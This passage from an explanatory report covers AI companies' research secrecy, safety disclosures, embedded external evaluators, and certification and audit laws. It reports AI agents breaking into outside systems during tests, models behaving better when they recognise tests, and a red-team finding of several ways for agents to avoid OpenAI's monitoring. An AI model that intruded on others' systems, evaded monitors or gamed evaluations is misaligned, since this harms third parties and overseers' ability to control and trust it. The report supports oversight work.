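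The case for withholding the name is weaker. Withholding it may have slowed some attackers, but the government's advice had already narrowed the possibilities, and ordinary operators had to choose between conflicting guesses. Soghoian fears operators will now rush their upgrades and cause outages. The companies could have removed much of the doubt with a zero-knowledge proof, though they would have had to reveal which algorithm it concerned.

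### What secrecy costs

When a finding is secret, other researchers can't correct it, simplify it or build on it. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Researchers then used the result to find slightly faster attacks on some lattice-based cryptographic systems. Publication helped potential attackers, but it also let the systems' defenders learn about the new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

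Telling a government first has its own risks. An agency that breaks codes may want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it, and outsiders can't tell how it weighs that use against public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported their discoveries "promptly", but without the dates nobody can check this.

The NSA may also have asked for more than discretion. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The sources said the agency was considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at important findings. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. If the research has stopped, defenders will learn about the next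 weakness later, while laboratories in other countries can keep looking for it.

Companies can also present commercial secrecy as caution, and outsiders can rarely tell the difference, as when OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data. Alarming announcements can help a company's business by advertising how capable its models are. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) describes both companies as trying to impress investors while reassuring governments about risk. A photo caption in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) dates Anthropic's stock market debut to 19 November, eleven days before the lattice papers.

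That timing doesn't show that Anthropic published the papers for publicity. Motives matter less for the lattice results, where anyone can judge the mathematics, than for the December weaknesses, where the public has to rely on the companies and on governments with interests of their own. A company that withholds a finding for safety could show its good faith by giving independent experts the full result, letting them publish their opinion and setting a date to reconsider the secrecy.

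### How much do leading laboratories publish?

Companies rarely announce that they have withheld a paper, so evidence of the practice is incomplete. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. According to its sources, the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. This is a change for Google, whose researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017.

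AI companies still publish a good deal of safety research, but they concentrate on certain subjects. Ilan Strauss and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers about generative AI. They compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six US universities. The companies increasingly studied how to align and test models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use them, such as bias. The study counted only published papers, so it can't show whether the companies neglected these problems or studied them privately. Companies see how millions of people use their products, and outside researchers usually can't get that information elsewhere.

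### Sharing safety findings between competitors

Bostrom's argument suggests that developers should share safety findings even when they keep other research secret. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. A company has little commercial reason to publish a result that favours its competitor, which makes the finding about o3 more credible.

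Developers can also share findings privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Private sharing suits a newly discovered way around safeguards, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. But outsiders can't see how much the members share, and developers outside the forum may never receive the warning.

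Most of this sharing is voluntary, and a company can stop when a finding would embarrass it or help a rival. Safety techniques can also be commercially valuable, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product. A sensible norm would be for developers to publish safety methods and failed experiments by default, but to send details of exploitable flaws first to every affected developer, whether or not it belongs to the forum. Developers of open-weight models need these warnings before release.

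## What do developers of closed models disclose, and who can check it?

A company that keeps its model closed holds most of the evidence about whether the model is safe. Outsiders can send requests to the model, but they can't see how the company trained it and uses it internally, or which warning signs staff noticed. They learn about these things mainly from documents the company writes.

### What developers publish

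| Document | What it covers | What a reader cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| System card, published with a new model | Tests of the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Whether the developer left out bad results, or whether the model recognised the tests and behaved better than usual |
| Safety framework | Which abilities the developer considers dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches them | Whether staff follow it |
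| Risk report | An argument, updated every few months, about how likely the developer's models are to cause a catastrophe | The internal evidence behind the argument |
| Incident report | What went wrong in a particular case, and why | Whether there were other cases |

Some system cards include tests by outsiders. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research tested the model for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), according to the lab's *Scheming research*.

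Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists two thresholds in its main safety policy that changed since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised the company for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that it had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

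Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misbehaviour it knows about will probably do little harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted that it had not noticed an eleven-month gap in one of its screening programs. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing so much, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst.

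The incidents a company reports depend on how thoroughly it searches for them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it found the fourth of its models' break-ins, which its own search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with the nonprofit evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious. Readers still have to trust this second search, in which Claude judged the behaviour of other Claude models.

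### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other US universities have scored companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the third edition and covers 13 companies, with one main model for each. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, on matters such as training data, the model's design, how people use it and how the company handles complaints.

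Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies did worst on training data. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

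The fall since 2024 is partly because the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists six companies whose reports the researchers had to compile themselves. Two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, had prepared their own the year before. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

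The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, both overall and in every area. IBM accounts for much of that lead, since its score alone adds 19 points to the group's average. DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Meta were all in the bottom half, so publishing weights evidently doesn't make a company open about anything else. The type of customer may matter more, because companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest about how they built their models. Business customers can demand such information before they sign a contract.

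A high score doesn't show that a company's disclosures are true or that its model is safe. A company earns the same point for publishing a bad test result as for a good one. The scores also go out of date quickly. The researchers assessed OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and both companies have since replaced those models with much more capable ones.

### What the law requires

The EU and California now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on suppliers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and suppliers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on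 1 January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties if a model poses systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data | A basic report on each new model; larger developers add a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
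| What stays private | Technical documentation, for regulators and businesses that build on the model; reports of serious incidents, for regulators | Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use, for state officials |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Suppliers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They must also use independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already judged safe. They report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They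 publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only where doing so would help people assess or reduce systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

SB 53 requires more public disclosure. Larger developers must publish their frameworks and follow them, and must state how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain in general terms what they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

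These rules have weaknesses. Making a framework binding gives a company a reason to promise less in it, and the weaker framework that Calvin criticised is the one Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or a catastrophe, so a model that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test may not count. California's attorney general can punish a false statement only after discovering that it is false. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't build public trust by itself.

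### Assessors inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release, which told them little about risks that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. That risk may depend on how well the company monitors the model, which an outsider can't learn by sending it requests.

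METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of deeper access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In September, Amodei promised to go further and give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same access.

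Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish conclusions they can justify.

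OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. They are more limited, and they differ from one another. The table compares two of them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
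| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions but not block a report | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

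The other two assessors are METR, which will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks like contract work. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, likewise says that the lab's own access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

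The terms do include some protections. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports that it is allowed to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

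Money is less of a problem than one might expect, because some assessors take no fees from the companies they assess and so can criticise them without losing income. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and desks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) quotes METR as saying that it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its latest assessment but no payment.

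*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every three months. It suggests that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. OpenAI's assessors cover some of these areas, but a six-week visit is too short to show whether good practice lasts.

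### What METR found

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report came before the new arrangement could produce anything. The review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one made the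 reviewers think that the company monitored its models less effectively than public evidence suggested.

The reason for METR's agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because the argument that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited gets weaker with every new model. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

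Closer access allowed METR to report more in November. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but was very unsure.

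Access also showed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it suggested a margin below two that the private figures did not support. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

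Readers can't check most of this. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so and list the kinds of evidence missing. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December. She wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that METR's work was hard to verify without it.

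METR has also found practical faults at OpenAI. Its report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, which testing the released models could not have revealed. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

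Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't expel its examiners. METR's published criticisms are evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to be useful. The objection about access is harder to answer, and only a law could give an assessor the right to stay.

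Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects instead that an assessor's verdict depends heavily on personal judgement, because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can verify a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that many people can argue over it and develop better standards. Her argument fits the November assessment well, since METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic then redacted. A company that can't publish such evidence now could show it to a second independent team, and publish it once competitors can no longer gain much from it.

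### Testing without permission

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company, so they test its models through ordinary customer accounts. The terms of service usually forbid trying to get round safeguards, which a safety test may require. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen's account during the research, and banned him again when he opened new ones.

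Researchers also face legal risks. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and copyright law restricts breaking technical locks. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for racial bias rather than for security flaws. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on bias and other harmful output. It reasoned that copyright law was not the main obstacle, since companies could still suspend researchers' accounts.

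A year before their proposals on reporting flaws, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies should promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, because a criminal who gets caught can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

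Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. The promise doesn't clearly protect a researcher who tests without such access. SB 53 doesn't protect that researcher either, since its whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the most serious risks.

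## How would certification work, and what would a certificate prove?

Few people who depend on a closed model will read a 186-page risk report, and fewer could judge whether it is right. A certificate can spare them both tasks. Makers of electrical goods have used certification schemes for more than a century. Most of the parts needed to certify advanced AI don't exist yet. Three US states passed laws in 2026 that could help create them, and a bill in Congress would go further.

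### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions, but worries that it might reveal one patient's records to another. A certificate can reassure the hospital only if people have done a series of jobs well:

1. **Standard:** experts agree on a requirement, for example that the chatbot must keep each patient's records from all other patients, even those who try to trick it.
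2. **Test method:** they specify which tricks to try, how often, and how many failures to allow. Two laboratories that follow the method should reach the same verdict.
3. **Assessment:** an assessor independent of the developer runs the tests and reports the results.
4. **Accreditation:** a recognised body checks that the assessor is competent and independent, partly by watching it work.
5. **Certificate:** the certifier, often the same organisation as the assessor, states which version passed, for which uses, and when the certificate expires.
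6. **Surveillance:** the assessor returns at intervals, repeats some of the tests, and looks into complaints and changes.
7. **Withdrawal:** if the chatbot no longer meets the standard, the certifier cancels the certificate and tells the public.

Buyers can easily overlook a certificate's scope. If the developer replaces the language model inside the chatbot, the old results may no longer hold, and the hospital may not notice the change. The certificate also does not cover copies of an open-weight model that somebody else has altered. Without continued surveillance and a way to withdraw the certificate, the hospital knows only how the chatbot behaved when the assessor tested it.

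The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do only part of this, because they have no agreed standard to apply and no outside body has accredited them. Their reports can be more informative than a certificate, but a hospital would find them much harder to use.

### Models, companies, claims and auditors

A certificate for a model means that a particular version passed particular tests, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that an AI is "certified". No generally accepted scheme of this kind exists for the most serious dangers of frontier models.

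Companies can already get a certificate for their management system, the procedures by which they run their AI work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. ISO writes the standard, but other organisations issue the certificates, which normally last three years, with a surveillance visit each year. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 from Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The standard covers how a company manages risk and sets no limit on how dangerous its models may be. The fact that Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 therefore doesn't show that Schellman made a mistake.

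Other schemes certify one narrow claim. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, launched Fairly Trained in January 2024. It certifies that a developer had permission to use the copyrighted material in its model's training data, and it bases its decision mainly on information the developer submits. A musician can tell exactly what the label means, though she still relies on the developer's honesty. The label doesn't cover whether the model is accurate, unbiased or safe.

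Broader labels are harder to interpret. In 2024 the Forum on Information and Democracy, an international body that grew out of the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, recommended a voluntary certification scheme for AI companies, inspired by Fairtrade. Shoppers who see a Fairtrade mark on coffee have a rough idea of what the farmer gained, but it is less clear what they should conclude from a mark that combines privacy, fairness and safety, because a company might be excellent at one and barely adequate at another.

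Finally, a government can approve the auditor. Approval shows that the auditor met some conditions, but not that any model it examined is safe, since a good auditor will fail some models. California's new laws take this approach, and one of them requires the state to say on its website that publishing criteria for auditors isn't an endorsement of any AI system.

### The independent verification model

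Much of the recent legislation draws on an idea promoted by Fathom, a US nonprofit that says it takes no money from corporations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, and licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in, and those whose systems pass gain a trusted label and "legal clarity". Separate organisations build the model, test it and set the standard.

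For example, a government might decide that a model must not significantly help a beginner make a biological weapon. It would leave the choice of tests to the IVOs, which could change them as models improved. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. He argues that technical standards written into law would soon be out of date, and that private bodies could attract engineers and safety experts that the government lacks.

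Competition may work less well among AI verifiers than in other markets. A builder whose roofs collapse loses customers, but a catastrophe caused by AI would be rare and may never happen. For years, a careless verifier could have the same spotless record as a careful one while being cheaper and quicker. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". To hold them accountable before a disaster, the government would have to test the verifiers itself.

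Fathom describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on independent verification, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. Existing certification schemes most need standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's voluntary 2023 framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. That description leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, but neither document defines how much risk is acceptable.

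### California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that check AI, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can gain or lose IVO status. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, can explain their methods and are free of the developer's control. Applicants must also name the benchmarks and measurements they propose to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and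 engineers from competing AI companies.

The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for a conflict of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity or false statements. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. This amounts to a form of accreditation, with surveillance and withdrawal, for the assessor rather than the AI. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the law doesn't create a certificate for those that do.

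AB 1405 is stricter because it bars anyone who hasn't registered from selling or conducting a covered AI audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029 and that the ban applies from then on. Covered audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the rules, and the public can report misconduct. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements because they already answer to their own state board.

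California therefore plans to regulate auditors before it requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law requires independent audits of developers' compliance. Regulating auditors first makes some sense, because requiring developers to hire a qualified auditor is of little use if nobody has defined "qualified". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

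### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois took the opposite approach and required audits first. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that reaches this size later has 90 days to do so.

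The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The audit report, signed by the lead auditor, must describe any important departures from those rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, a small sum for a company of this size.

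A clean audit report would show that the company kept the promises it chose to make. The law requires each developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous abilities but doesn't set any itself. A firm with a demanding framework could therefore fail on a requirement that a firm with a vague framework never set for itself. The audit is still valuable because it checks whether staff follow the framework at all.

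Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and other material they reasonably need. But the developer may make them read it on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. State officials receive the same redacted report as the public. Illinois has no body that accredits auditors, so the developer must judge whether the auditor it hires has the competence the law requires.

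Virginia has only ordered a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for IVOs. The governor approved the bill, HB 797, on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) set a deadline of 1 November for the commission's report. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what a scheme would cost and, if it favoured a scheme, whether a state agency could license the verifiers. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill as a "broad, mandatory" verification regime, but the enacted version imposes nothing on developers.

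### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious plan is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

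The bill separates the question of whether a company follows its own safety framework from whether that framework is good enough. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its framework. The rules closely resemble those in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

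A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. King writes that each IVO would report every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the findings. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. No state law gives an assessor's findings a comparable legal effect.

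The weak point is the standard, which requires an IVO to decide whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no common unit for comparing faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest IVOs could examine the same evidence and disagree. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements might narrow the disagreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill does little to set up the office that would have to do this work.

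The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. Its sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as one of the ban's targets, though it is unclear how a ban on "new" duties would affect an existing law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill. Even a company that would rather have no audits may well prefer one federal audit to several state ones.

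The schemes differ as follows:

| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law; criteria due by 2028 and register by 2029 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
| **Who sets the standard?** | IVOs propose methods, and the state identifies existing standards | The developer, within headings set by law | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Congress sets the aim, and IVOs interpret it |
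| **Who checks?** | A designated IVO or registered auditor | Any competent, independent auditor | Any competent, independent auditor | A licensed IVO |
| **Who pays?** | Whoever hires the IVO | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| **Is it voluntary?** | For developers, yes | No | No | No |
| **What does passing bring?** | Evidence that a court can consider | Compliance with the law | Compliance with the law | A favourable opinion for the government |

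None of these would give the hospital a simple certificate for its chatbot. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* notes that IVOs' reports to the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn least about the most important assessments.

### What a pass is worth

Even a complete chain can't make a certificate more reliable than the test behind it. Suppose 1,000 models come up for certification, and 100 of them (10%) are dangerous in a way that the standard forbids. The test wrongly fails 5% of the safe models. Compare a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones with a test that catches 40%:

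| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| All models that pass | 875 | 915 |
| **Chance that a passed model is dangerous** | **2.3%** | **6.6%** |

In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly fails, the chance that a passed model is dangerous is

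p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Without a test, a buyer who picks a model at random faces a 10% risk of getting a dangerous one. The better test cuts that risk by more than three quarters and the weaker one by only about a third, yet the two certificates could look identical. To tell them apart, a buyer would need to know how often each test misses dangerous models, and certifiers seldom have that figure for AI.

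The result also depends on how many of the submitted models are dangerous. If 30% were dangerous instead of 10%, the better test would leave a risk of 8.3%, which is higher than the weaker test left at 10%. As models become more capable, more of them may be able to do serious harm, so a certificate could lose value even if the assessor is just as careful.

Whether 2.3% is acceptable depends on the harm. A shop might tolerate it for a chatbot that sometimes quotes the wrong price. It would be far too high for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and the certifier would need a much better test or additional safeguards. Stricter tests can also fail safe models. Here, 45 safe models fail, and their developers lose time and customers.

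### Can anyone measure the danger?

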